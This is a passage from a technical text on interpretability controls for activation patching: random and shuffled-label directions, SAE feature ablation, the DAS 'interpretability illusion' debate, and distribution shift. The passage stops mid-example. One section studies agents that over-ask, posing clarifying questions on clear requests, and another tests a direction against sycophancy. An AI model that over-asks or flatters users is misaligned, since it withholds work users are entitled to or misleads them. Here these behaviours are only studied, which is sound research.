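When a direction changes behaviour, the effect may come from only a small part of what the direction contains. Tiwari and colleagues removed a truth direction from Gemma's activation, which switched the model's "True" or "False" answer on 18.1% of statements. They then removed sets of 16 features, out of the 16,384 in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, to see which of them produced the effect.

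| What they removed | Answers that switched |
|---|---|
| The whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen by alignment with the direction and by strength in the activations | 17.6% |
| 16 features ranked high for both the probe and the model's answer | 12.1% |
| 16 features most closely aligned with the direction | 6–7% |
| 16 random features | about 1% |

The features most aligned with the direction had little effect because alignment doesn't account for how active a feature is. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a typical strength of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the projection, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and a strength of 5 adds 1.5. Only 3 of the 16 most aligned features were also in the set that ranked high for both the probe and the answer. The size of the disturbance doesn't explain the difference, since removing the most aligned features took away 13.9% of the activation's length,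 while removing that set took away 5.7%. A direction named after its closest dictionary features may therefore be named after features with little effect.

It is less clear whether the effective features represent truth. When instructed to answer deceptively, the model answered "True" to 710 of 800 statements. Removing 16 effective features switched 12% of the "True" answers to "False" but only 4% of the "False" answers to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. A direction that only made the word "True" more likely could produce the same pattern. Repeating the test with a different answer format, such as "A" for true and "B" for false with the letters swapped on half the prompts, would separate the effect of a statement's truth from the effect of the word "True".

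### What each control rules out

No single control can establish a direction's name. Each one tests a particular alternative explanation for the change in behaviour.

| Control | Explanation it rules out if it has little effect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions with a shift of equal size | Almost any disturbance of this size would do | Directions that overlap with v |
| Directions estimated from shuffled labels | The estimation method produces effective directions whatever the labels | Confounds that go with the real labels |
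| Complementary patch | The rest of the donor's activation does the same | What v represents |
| Rival direction, such as output style | The effect comes from that rival | Rivals nobody tested |
| Direction for a related belief | The effect comes from that belief at this site | Use of the belief at other sites |

If the direction represents the feature it is named after, the effect should persist on prompt families that weren't used to estimate it. If it does persist, it doesn't depend on the wording of the estimation prompts, although the test can't rule out a confound shared by every family. The test can be demanding. For example, the sentiment direction of Tigges and colleagues worked far less well on phrases from real film reviews than on template reviews.

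#### Random directions

A random direction is a fair control only if the edit along it moves the activation as far as the real patch does. Replacing the recipient's projection onto a random direction with the donor's usually moves the activation much less. Suppose the donor and recipient activations differ by a vector of length 20 in a space of 4,000 dimensions. The difference along v might be 10, but along a random direction it is typically about 20/√4000, or 0.3. The experimenter should instead move the recipient along the random direction by the same distance as the patch moves it along v.

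Removing a projection changes the activations more when they extend further along the direction. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore uses random directions whose projections have a variance within 20% of the probe direction's. Across 32 combinations of model and task, removing these random directions never lowered performance by more than 0.4%.

One random direction is also too few. In a steering experiment on OLMo, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports that a single random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 points at twice that strength. The real direction's effects were several times larger, so the conclusion held, but the comparison had to include the random edit as well as no edit.

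Two edits of equal size may disturb the model by different amounts, because later layers respond more strongly along some directions than others. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) therefore scaled every direction until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by about the same amount. They tested a direction against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. Adding it to the activations of Qwen3-14B raised the relevant logit difference by 4.23, which they compared with the results for three families of 320 control directions.

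| Control directions | Effect that 95% of them stayed below | Number with an effect above 4.23 | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the tested direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random mixtures of the eight largest principal components | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

The random directions were nearly perpendicular to the tested direction, v, with cosines typically about 0.014 in magnitude. Comparing v with them could only show that its effect was larger than that of unrelated directions. Some of them still had more than half of v's effect, which suggests that matching by length alone can make a control's effect look too small.

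The shuffled-label controls had the opposite problem. To make them, Luo and colleagues randomly reversed the activation differences within prompt pairs before averaging. If the differences all lie close to one line, their average stays close to that line even after some are reversed, and scaling it back to a standard length can nearly restore the original direction. For instance, if one of four differences of (1, 0) is reversed, the average is (0.5, 0), which scales to (1, 0). All four controls that beat the tested direction had a cosine above 0.80 with it. Their success is therefore poor evidence against the direction, and anyone who uses shuffled labels should report the cosines too.

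Results are clearer in other models. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested steering directions for seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The steering directions did substantially better than random directions of equal length, directions computed from shuffled labels, and directions matched by their effect on unrelated text.

#### Complementary patches and rival directions

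The complementary patch can't show whether a direction's effect comes from the feature the direction is named after. In Yu and colleagues' tool-choice experiment, this patch switched few choices, but it remained doubtful whether the direction's effect came from source role.

To test a name, the experimenter has to propose a rival and patch along that too. If the rival direction r overlaps with v, it also helps to patch along the part of v that is perpendicular to r:

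v' = v − (v·r)r, scaled to length 1.

In the politeness example, v is (0.6, 0.8) and r is (0, 1), so v' is (1, 0), the direction for instructions alone. Adding 6v' leaves politeness unchanged, and since the model uses only politeness, its answer would stay the same. The original effect would then belong to the rival feature, politeness. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) cautions that reducing the linear overlap between directions doesn't make the underlying features independent. It also matches its random and shuffled-label controls to the real edit's layer, step, strength, sign and size, which makes them easy to compare with that edit.

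### Asking or acting in five model families

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) combined several of these controls to study why agents over-ask, meaning that they ask a question about a clear request. An agent received a request such as "Ship the Sam draft now" and a list of three items, and had to reply with either an action or one clarifying question. Each request came in two versions with the same wording but different items, which made the request clear in one version and ambiguous in the other.

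The experiment required models that sometimes asked and sometimes acted on clear requests, and only 5 of 13 model families did both. Four of them asked on 84% to 90% of clear requests, and Phi-4 asked on 36%. The results therefore apply to a selected group of open-weight models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, in an artificial task.

Zavattari and colleagues trained a logistic probe on activations at the last prompt token to predict whether the model would ask, using only clear requests. They took the probe's normalised weights as the behaviour direction. The probe was almost perfect at some layers in every model family, but a classifier that used only the prompt's contents also scored 0.93 to 0.99 on Qwen, so they based their claim on interventions.

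They took over-asking episodes and set the projection onto the behaviour direction to one of two target values. The milder target was the average projection in episodes where the model had acted. The stronger target went further in the same direction, by the difference between the acting and asking averages. For example, if the averages were −4 for asking and 2 for acting, the difference would be 6 and the targets would be 2 and 8. They chose the layer and the target on training episodes, then ran the edit once on test episodes. An episode counted as a flip if the token that opens an action became more likely than the one that opens a question.

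| Model | Layer | Flips at the acting average | Flips one gap beyond it | Test episodes | Flips with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28 of 36 | 20% | 97% | 74 | 0 |
| gemma-2-2b | 21 of 26 | 12% | 83% | 76 | 0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 21 of 32 | 20% | 72% | 79 | 0 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 22 of 40 | 16% | 95% | 81 | 0 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 22 of 40 | 75% | 100% | 24 | 0 |

In four families, setting the projection to a value typical of acting left at least 80% of the over-asks unchanged. The normal difference in the projection therefore accounts for only a small part of the decision, at least at this site. It accounts for much more in Phi-4, though that result comes from only 24 episodes. The stronger value shows that shifting activations along this direction can change the model's choice, but that value may lie outside the range the model normally produces.

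#### The missing random comparison

The column for random directions gives less support than it seems to. Zavattari and colleagues applied the same recipe along each random direction, setting its projection to the average for acting. Asking and acting have nearly the same average along a random direction, so the edit barely moved the activation. They acknowledge that this control tests the patching procedure and is not matched in size, and they did not record how far each edit moved the activation. They ran the control only at the milder value, so the flip rates of 72% to 100% have no random comparison.

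This leaves open whether an equally large shift in an arbitrary direction would also have turned questions into actions. General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, because when Qwen wrote its full reply after the edit, 99% of the replies were well-formed actions and 95% had the correct item. In gemma, all 65 episodes that flipped during generation led to the correct item. But a disturbance could make the word "ACTION" more likely without affecting the choice of item, because the edit applied only to the last prompt token and later tokens could still draw on the rest of the prompt. To settle this, one would need to test many random directions at both values, matching each shift to the size of the real edit in the same episode.

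#### A belief that the model can represent without using

To test whether models over-ask because they mistake clear requests for ambiguous ones, Zavattari and colleagues trained a second probe to distinguish the two. In four model families, this belief probe classified over-asked requests as clear, almost as firmly as requests on which the model acted. On Qwen, where negative scores mean "clear", over-asked requests averaged −2.22 and acted-on requests −2.65. On Phi-4 the gap was much larger, with averages of −12 and −41, so its over-asking seems to go with uncertainty about the request.

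Setting the projection onto the belief direction firmly to "clear" removed at most 1 of 74 over-asks in Qwen and none of 76 in gemma. Setting it firmly to "ambiguous" in episodes where the model had acted produced a question in none of 13 Qwen episodes and 1 of 12 gemma episodes. These last two samples are so small that the true rates could be as high as 23% and 35%. The belief and behaviour directions were also close to perpendicular in every family tested.

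Moving the belief at the same token did not reproduce the effect, which rules out one alternative explanation for the behaviour direction's effect in the two patched models, Qwen and gemma. Zavattari and colleagues go further and conclude that all four models know the request is clear and ask anyway. For OLMo and Mistral-Nemo, which were not patched, that conclusion is based only on the probe and the angle between the directions. For Qwen and gemma, the null result covers only the last prompt token. A model may use its assessment of the request at earlier tokens, and its decision may no longer depend on that assessment by the last one.

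#### Where output style beats the behaviour direction

The hardest test for the behaviour direction was a comparison with a rival direction based on output style. Zavattari and colleagues took clear requests and added a system instruction either to always ask a question first or to never ask. They used the difference between the average activations under the two instructions as the style direction, then set its projection in the same way as for the behaviour direction, at the milder value.

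| Direction | Flips in Qwen, layer 28 | Flips in gemma, layer 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 15 of 74 | 9 of 76 |
| Style | 5 of 74 | 76 of 76 |
| Random | 0 of 74 | 0 of 76 |

In Qwen, the behaviour direction outperformed the competing direction, and the two were nearly perpendicular, with cosines of 0.05 to 0.12. In gemma, the style direction flipped every episode. Its cosines with the behaviour direction were 0.48 to 0.53, so a shift of 10 along the behaviour direction also changes the style projection by about 5. This overlap could account for some or all of the behaviour direction's effect.

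The comparison has the same weakness as the random control, because the two edits were sized by the same procedure but not matched for how far they moved the activations. Explicit instructions to ask or not to ask may separate the activations much more than the model's own choices do, in which case the style edit was also larger than the behaviour edit. The label "style" is not neutral either, because an instruction never to ask changes what the agent should do as well as how it should write. The direction may therefore represent the decision to ask more directly than the behaviour probe does.

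Zavattari and colleagues tried to separate the behaviour direction from the style direction in gemma with a sparse autoencoder. Of the 50 features most strongly associated with each direction, 19 appeared in both lists, whereas unrelated lists would share 0.15 on average. In 78 over-asking episodes, they set groups of features to the average values those features take when the model acts. Editing the features found only in the behaviour list flipped no episodes, and neither did editing those found only in the style list. Editing the shared features flipped 4. Editing the ten features that best predicted the behaviour flipped 7, the only result statistically distinguishable from zero, but this edit also moved the style projection the most.

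These small numbers are consistent with the behaviour direction working in gemma through what it shares with style, but they don't establish it, because only four of the ten predictive features were among the shared ones and nobody tested the other six alone. The shared features may also represent something other than the behaviour or style, since automatic descriptions link some of them to asking questions and others to the word "ACTION", which opens the reply. A more direct test would patch separately along the part of the behaviour direction perpendicular to style and the part of the style direction perpendicular to behaviour, with shifts of equal size. If neither worked alone, the shared part would be the best candidate for the cause, but what it represents would still be unknown.

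## Directions that change the output more than the whole activation does

Patching one direction often changes the output more than a full-state patch does, even though the full-state patch includes the donor's projection onto every direction. This is especially common when the experimenter found the direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains directions on the effect of the patch. CausalGym, a benchmark for methods of finding directions, includes full-state patching as a baseline. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, calculate that CausalGym's published scores for DAS are typically two to three times those of the baseline.

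Patching one direction may change the output more than patching the full state because the direction isolates the feature, while the full-state patch also transfers other differences that counteract it. Another possible explanation is that the one-direction patch produces an effect that the network doesn't produce on ordinary prompts. In that case, a large effect would be weak evidence that the model uses the direction.

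### How a patch can activate a dormant pathway

The politeness example shows how the second explanation could work. Patching along v turned part of a difference that had no effect on the answer into a change in politeness, which did affect it. Patching the full state would have left both politeness and the answer unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues describe the general pattern and call it an interpretability illusion. It combines two perpendicular directions:

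- a disconnected direction, which varies between the prompts but has no effect on the output, because no later layer reads it;
- a dormant direction, which later layers do read but which hardly varies between natural prompts.

Patching along the disconnected direction or the dormant direction alone doesn't change the output. When the patch is along an equal mix of the two, the difference along the disconnected direction moves the activation along both. The movement along the dormant direction is half that difference, the most any mix can produce.

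They illustrate this with a network that has three hidden units and returns its input. For an input x, the hidden units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The table shows patches from a donor input of 5 into a recipient input of 1.

| What the patch replaces | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| All three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
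| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Projection onto (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

On ordinary inputs, the third unit carries the value to the output and the second unit is always 0. Patching along the direction that mixes the first two units produces the donor's output without changing the third unit. An experimenter who saw only the outputs could not tell this patch from the patch to the third unit.

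### An example in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, using prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". According to earlier work, heads in layers 7 and 8 produce a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to find the other name. Swapping the names in the first sentence reverses the signal without changing the correct answer. Inserting the reversed signal into the model's activations on the original prompt should therefore make it answer "John" instead of "Mary".

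They used DAS to train one direction in the residual stream after layer 8 and another in the hidden activations of that layer's MLP, both at the last token. The MLP lies between the heads that write the signal and the heads that use it, but the earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. They tested both directions on names and sentence templates not used in training.

They also split each direction into a part that later computation reads and a part that it doesn't. For the MLP this split is exact, because a matrix maps its 3,072 hidden activations to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. In the residual stream, every direction is read by some later component, so they counted as read only the 192 dimensions from which three of the name-copying heads compute their queries, which determine where a head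 attends.

| What they patched | Fall in the logit difference between the names | Answers switched to the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, whole activation | −8% (a rise) | 0.0% |
| MLP, trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, read part of the direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, unread part of the direction | 0% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
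| Residual stream, read part of the direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, unread part of the direction | 13.9% | 0.4% |

If the model's preference for the correct name falls by more than 100%, the model prefers the repeated name on average. Patching the trained direction in the MLP removed almost half of the preference for the correct name, while patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened it. Removing the direction's unread part eliminated most of the direction's effect, although the unread part had no effect on its own. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect when its unread part was removed. Other tests also supported the residual-stream direction. For instance, only the heads known to produce the position signal wrote noticeably different values along it for the two name orders.

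To test whether the result depended on what the MLP had learned, the researchers trained a direction in an MLP with random weights. They patched that direction and added the resulting change in the random MLP's output to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than patching the original direction did. The effect therefore seems to depend on the layer's position between the two groups of heads, and they expect such directions to exist in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components. Any such MLP can write to the direction that carries the signal, and its many unread dimensions are likely to contain traces of the signal.

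### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). Several of them had developed DAS, and they regard these results as discoveries about how networks distribute information.

Their main argument is that a network's activations can vary along directions that later layers don't read. In the three-unit network, activations vary along (1, 0, 1), while the output reads (0, 2, 1), which is about 72 degrees away. Even the third unit, which everyone accepts as the real route, therefore has a large unread part. Its direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of (0, 0.4, 0.2), which the output reads, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which it doesn't. When the input changes from 1 to 5, the unread part supplies 3.2 of the projection shift of 4. Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with the read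 part alone would raise the output only to 1.8, so the third unit would count as an illusion too.

This figure comes from using the read part at its original length of 0.45. The patching formula requires a unit vector, and scaling the read part to length 1 gives an output of 5. This removes the shortfall, although Wu and colleagues say that scaling would make it larger. The mixed direction's read part also gives 5 when scaled, because this output depends on only one direction and both read parts lie along it. The test can't distinguish the real route from the dormant one in this network, so Wu and colleagues' wider objection to the test stands here. The test is more informative in GPT-2's MLP, where the read space has 768 dimensions and different directions have different read parts.

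They also point out that a network has no single correct set of units. After a suitable rotation, the three-unit network has a unit that corresponds to the mixed direction and carries the input to the output. Makelov and colleagues concede this for their example, but reply that a rotation with the same effect in a real transformer would have to combine activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream, which appear to do different kinds of work.

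The rest of the reply concerns the evidence from real models. GPT-2 completes 91.6% of these sentences correctly, yet patching the MLP direction switched only 4.2% of its answers. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that a percentage fall in the logit difference can be misleading. If a patch reduces the probability of one of two answers from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the model's behaviour hardly changes. That concern applies less here, because the average logit difference on the test prompts was about 3.3. A 46.7% fall is therefore about 1.5, enough to reduce the odds in favour of the correct name almost fivefold. Several components contribute to the position signal, so one of them could matter without switching many answers by itself.

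Their objection to a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues also trained directions that made GPT-2 XL replace one fact with another. They trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Each direction only had to make the model return the donor's answer, and many directions may do that. The indirect-object experiment avoids this problem because its test used new names and templates.

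The two groups agree that patching can activate a pathway the model does not use on ordinary prompts, but disagree about whether an explanation of the model should include it. Makelov and colleagues want to describe the computation the model performs on ordinary prompts. They acknowledge that the MLP could contain two subspaces that carry the position signal and cancel each other out, but think this is unlikely to happen in every such layer. Wu and colleagues would consider a well-supported example of such a pathway interesting evidence of latent causal structure.

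A successful patch is enough to show that such a pathway exists, but not that the model uses it on ordinary prompts.

### The effects of perpendicular parts add up

Tanyel and Ayvaz explain when a direction can have a larger effect than the full state. Let Δ = h_D − h_R be the difference between the donor's and recipient's activations, and let w be the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the activation. The gradient shows how much the output changes for a small movement in each dimension, and they evaluate it halfway between the two activations. To first order, meaning that the output changes roughly linearly between the activations, the effect of patching along a unit vector d is

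(w·d)(d·Δ).

The factor d·Δ is the projection shift, and w·d is how strongly the output responds to movement along d. The full-state patch moves the activation by all of Δ, so its effect is w·Δ. If d₁, d₂, … are perpendicular unit vectors that span the whole space, then

w·Δ = (w·d₁)(d₁·Δ) + (w·d₂)(d₂·Δ) + …

The effects of patching perpendicular parts of the activation therefore add up to the effect of patching all of it. Patching one part changes the output more than patching the whole activation exactly when the other parts together move the output in the opposite direction. In Yu and colleagues' tool-choice experiment, the role direction and the rest of the activation both moved the output towards the donor's answer, so the direction did not have a larger effect than the whole activation.

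A two-dimensional example shows how patching one direction can change the output more than patching the whole activation. Let Δ = (1, 0), so the prompts' activations differ only in the first entry. The table gives the effects of patching along directions at different angles to Δ, and along the direction perpendicular to each, for two choices of w.

| Angle between d and Δ | Effect of d, w = (1, 1) | Effect of the perpendicular | Effect of d, w = (0, 1) | Effect of the perpendicular |
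|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 22.5° | 1.207 | −0.207 | 0.354 | −0.354 |
| 45° | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Full state | 1 | – | 0 | – |

With w = (1, 1), the output responds equally to both entries. The direction that changes the output most lies halfway between Δ and w, 22.5 degrees from each. Patching along it moves the activation by (0.854, 0.354) and changes the output by 1.207. The donor and recipient have the same second entry, so the 0.354 change to that entry doesn't reflect any difference between the prompts. Patching along the perpendicular direction moves the activation by (0.146, −0.354) and changes the output by −0.207. The full-state patch combines both movements, so the changes to the second entry cancel.

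The prompts differ only along (1, 0), and patching that direction has the same effect as patching the full state. Patching the remainder has a negative effect only because it undoes a movement that the patch along d introduced. The best direction therefore doesn't isolate the feature better than the other directions do.

With w = (0, 1), the output doesn't depend on the entry that differs, so the full-state patch has no effect. Patching along the direction at 45 degrees still gives 0.5. This is the simplest form of the illusion, with a disconnected first entry and a dormant second one.

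For a single pair with a positive full-state effect, the largest effect that any direction can have is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the full-state effect, where θ is the angle between w and Δ. The factor is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 1.5 at 60 degrees and about 3.4 at 80. In the three-unit network, it is 2.08, so some direction would raise the output from 1 to 9.3, far past the donor's 5. The mixed direction gives exactly the full-state effect. An illusion therefore doesn't have to produce an excess, and comparing sizes would miss this one.

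### How the training objective produces the excess

DAS usually trains a direction by minimising cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the patched model gives to the donor's answer. Suppose the unpatched model has a logit difference of 3 in favour of that answer on the donor prompt. If there are only two possible answers, that answer has a probability of 95% and the cross-entropy is 0.049. A direction that raises the logit difference to 6 lowers the cross-entropy to 0.002, so training favours that direction even though it overshoots the model's behaviour on the donor prompt. Minimising the squared difference between the patch's effect and the total effect instead would penalise overshooting.

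Tanyel and Ayvaz compared these objectives on 90 tasks in 14 open-weight base models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included grammatical agreement, sentiment, facts about cities and the indirect-object task. They first patched the last token's activation after the final layer. A full-state patch there has exactly the total effect, because the model computes the next token from that activation alone. They changed only the objective between training runs, which started from the same random directions.

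| Training objective | Effect of the trained direction, compared with the total effect |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Median of 1.64 to 3.00 times, depending on the model |
| Squared difference from the total effect | Within 3.0% in the median case |
| Distance from the donor run's next-token distribution | Median of 0.91 to 1.06 times, depending on the model |

Patching a direction trained with cross-entropy changed the output more than patching the whole activation in 1,103 of 1,168 model-task combinations. On tasks with only two possible answers, the median angle between the output's gradient and the mean difference between activations was 79.7 degrees, so a single direction could have a much larger effect than the whole activation. In models without a cap on their logits, this angle predicted the largest effect of any direction to within a few per cent before any direction was trained.

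The excess could still have been legitimate if the prompts differed in a second feature that worked against the first. CausalGym's pairs for subject–verb agreement, for example, change the noun as well as its number, as in "senators" and "minister". Tanyel and Ayvaz made new pairs that differed only in number, such as "senators" and "senator". The trained direction's effect still exceeded the total effect in all 84 combinations of model and task, by about as much as before. Changing only the noun had no effect on average. A second feature therefore doesn't explain the excess in these tasks.

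A direction can still change the output more than the whole activation does when tested on new examples, because the shift that produces the excess can generalise. On newly worded prompts about cities, cross-entropy directions exceeded the total effect in 223 of the 224 cases where it was possible for a single direction to do so.

A single direction can also be too restrictive to exceed the full-state effect across prompt pairs with different answers. Suppose Δ = w = (1, 0) for one pair and Δ = w = (0, 1) for another. The full-state effect is 1 for both. A direction that gives 1 for one pair gives 0 for the other, and no direction averages more than 0.5. On the indirect-object task with twenty names, the best single direction stayed below the total effect in every model, but 16 or more directions trained together with DAS exceeded it in every case.

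#### Earlier layers and attention

In six models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters, Tanyel and Ayvaz also trained directions at sites throughout the network. Patching the cross-entropy direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the full state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 of them, it changed the output even though patching the full state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with a patch to another part of the prompt. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4% of the total effect.

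In one example, a film review starts "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". At layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the whole activation on the verb produced about 10% of the total effect, while patching only the trained direction produced 86%. Keeping all later attention weights at their values from the unpatched run reduced the direction's effect to 9%.

A direction can have this effect because how much later tokens attend to the patched token depends on its activation. Moving the activation along the direction can raise this attention, and so pass more information to the later tokens, even where patching in the donor's whole activation would leave the attention nearly unchanged. Across all sites, holding the attention weights fixed removed 58% of the directions' summed excess but only 10% of the summed full-state effect.

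The result again depended on the training objective. Directions trained to match the total effect exceeded the effect of the full-state patch by a median of 9% of the total effect, because most sites carry only part of the total. Directions trained to match the full-state effect at the same site came close to it, but they were trained to do so, so the match doesn't show that they represent the feature.

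These results come from one preprint. The first-order theory is less accurate in earlier layers, and at least one trained direction exceeded the theoretical maximum at 4,894 sites, mostly through attention. But the comparison between the direction and the full state uses measured effects, so it doesn't depend on the theory.

#### Why a difference of means does not seek the excess

A difference of means is calculated from the activations alone, without regard to their effect on the output. If every pair of prompts differs along the same line, the difference of means recovers that line, and patching along it moves the activation by all of Δ, just as a full-state patch does. In the two-dimensional example, this is the direction at 0 degrees. When w = (1, 1), patching along the gradient, at 45 degrees, also gives the full-state effect, and only directions between these two give a larger one.

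Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this without training any directions. Summed over the sites in the six smaller models, excluding the indirect-object task, patching along the difference of means produced 0.88 times the effect of patching the full state, and patching along the average gradient produced 0.93 times. Patching along the direction halfway between them produced 2.11 times. The excess over the full-state effect therefore comes from the choice of direction, and training with cross-entropy is one way to find such a direction.

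CausalGym shows the same contrast between methods, although an error in its released code complicates the comparison. The code swaps the donor's and recipient's token positions, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. On the other ten, DAS scored higher than full-state patching in all 90 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600. After Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected the error and re-ran five model sizes, differences of means and probes scored close to full-state patching on the 19 affected tasks, and DAS still scored higher than full-state patching on all 19.

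Patching a difference-of-means direction can still happen to change the output more than patching the full state does, as in the politeness example, so the full-state comparison is useful for untrained directions too.

### When a full-state patch exceeds the total effect

Patching the whole activation at some positions can change the output more than switching the entire prompt does. When Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the whole activations on the adjective and the verb of sentiment prompts in Pythia-410m, they got 120.3% of the total effect at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15. The lower ends of the confidence intervals were at least 104%. Pythia-410m was the only one of the seven models in this test to exceed 100%.

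This patch uses no trained direction. The patched run combines the donor's activations on two words with the recipient's activations everywhere else, a combination that neither prompt produces by itself. Suppose inserting the donor's activations on these words moves the logit difference by 12, and then switching everything else to the donor moves it back by 2. The total effect is 10, so the patch produces 120% of it.

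The full-state effect is guaranteed to equal the total effect only if the patch covers everything through which the prompt can affect the output, such as all positions at one layer or the last token's activation after the final layer. Otherwise, the full-state effect can be larger than the total effect, so a direction patched at one position can exceed 100% of the total effect without exceeding the full-state effect at that position.

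### Checks to report with the effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing any direction with the full state at its own site, and Makelov and colleagues recommend tests of the pathway that the patch uses. Together, their recommendations lead to the following procedure:

1. Patch the whole activation at the same site, on the same prompt pairs, and report its effect beside the direction's, with confidence intervals for both and for the difference between them. An excess over the full-state effect is not additional evidence for the direction.
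2. If the full-state effect is close to zero, patch the site together with one other part of the prompt and measure how much the site adds. Another position may hold a copy of the same information. If the site still adds nothing, the direction's effect is not evidence that ordinary prompts use the site.
3. Split v into its read and unread parts, scale the read part to length 1 and patch along it alone. A large loss of effect suggests that the original patch depended on differences that later layers ignore.
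4. Run ordinary prompts from both conditions and compare how far apart they lie along each part. In GPT-2's MLP, the two name orders were much further apart along the unread part than along the read part.
5. Repeat the patch with later attention weights fixed at their values from the unpatched run, to see how much of the effect depends on changes in attention.

The comparison with the full state should use logit differences, because flip rates can't show an excess when both patches switch every answer. It should also include confidence intervals, since some published excesses may be due to chance. Tigges and colleagues reported that patching a DAS direction for sentiment in Pythia-1.4b at every position of a layer produced 109.8% of the total effect, where a full-state patch produces exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz re-ran the experiment with three random starting points and obtained 114.7%,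 but the confidence interval ran from 85.0% to 137.4%.

Splitting v is harder in the residual stream because later layers together read every dimension. Makelov and colleagues could use the queries of three heads because earlier work had identified those heads. The gradient of the output would not be a good substitute. If we treated it as the only read direction, every direction not perpendicular to it would have the same read part after scaling, and the test would fail for the same reason as in the three-unit network.

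No single comparison can show whether a direction is part of the model's normal computation. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 had a larger effect than the full state (140.7% against 123.6%), but it kept most of that effect without its unread part. The excess is therefore a reason to report a smaller effect rather than to reject the direction. The mixed direction in the three-unit network passes both tests, since its effect equals the full-state effect and its scaled read part has the same effect. But the patched activation, (3, 2, 1), shows that this direction is not part of the network's normal computation, because without patching the second entry is 0 for every input the network can receive.

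## Distribution shift: patched activations the model would not produce

The patched activation (3, 2, 1) is easy to recognise as unnatural because its second entry is 2, while that entry is 0 on every ordinary input. An activation can be just as unnatural when each entry has an ordinary value, if those values never occur together. Projection patching can produce such an activation because it combines the donor's value on v with the recipient's values in all directions orthogonal to v. The later layers then receive an input unlike any they process on ordinary prompts, so their response may reveal little about how the model normally works.

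### Natural values in an unnatural combination

Suppose an activation has two entries. Across ordinary prompts, each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.95. The recipient is (−2, −2), the donor is (2, 2) and v is (1, 0), so the patch produces (2, −2). Each entry is still two standard deviations from its mean, as in the donor and recipient. But because the entries are so strongly correlated, a first entry this high almost never occurs with a second entry this low.

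The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a whole activation is, allowing for such correlations. If μ is the mean of the natural activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, the distance of h from the mean is

D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

With a single entry, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. For two entries x and y with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, it becomes

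D = √((x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)).

The donor and the recipient each have a distance of √(0.4/0.0975), or about 2.0. The patched activation has a distance of √(15.6/0.0975), or about 12.6. All three vectors have length 2.83, so comparing lengths would not reveal the problem.

The range of natural values also depends on the recipient. If the entries are normally distributed, then among activations whose second entry is −2, the first averages −1.9 with a standard deviation of 0.31, so most values lie between −2.5 and −1.3. A target of 2 is ordinary across all prompts, but it is about 12.5 standard deviations above the average for a recipient whose second entry is −2.

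Patching along (0.71, 0.71) instead would turn the recipient into the donor, which is an activation the model produces. But this patch would change both entries, so we couldn't tell from the result which one mattered. When two features are correlated, isolating one of them makes the patched activation less like those the model produces.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues prove that exchanging coordinates almost always creates some unnatural activations. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin, taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the origin and therefore outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes contains every possible exchange. Similarly, projection patches along one direction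 always give natural activations exactly when every natural projection can occur with every natural remainder. The proof shows that some of these pairs do not occur naturally, but not how many.

An unnatural combination can also reproduce the donor's output by the wrong route. Grant and colleagues give the example of an output

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄,

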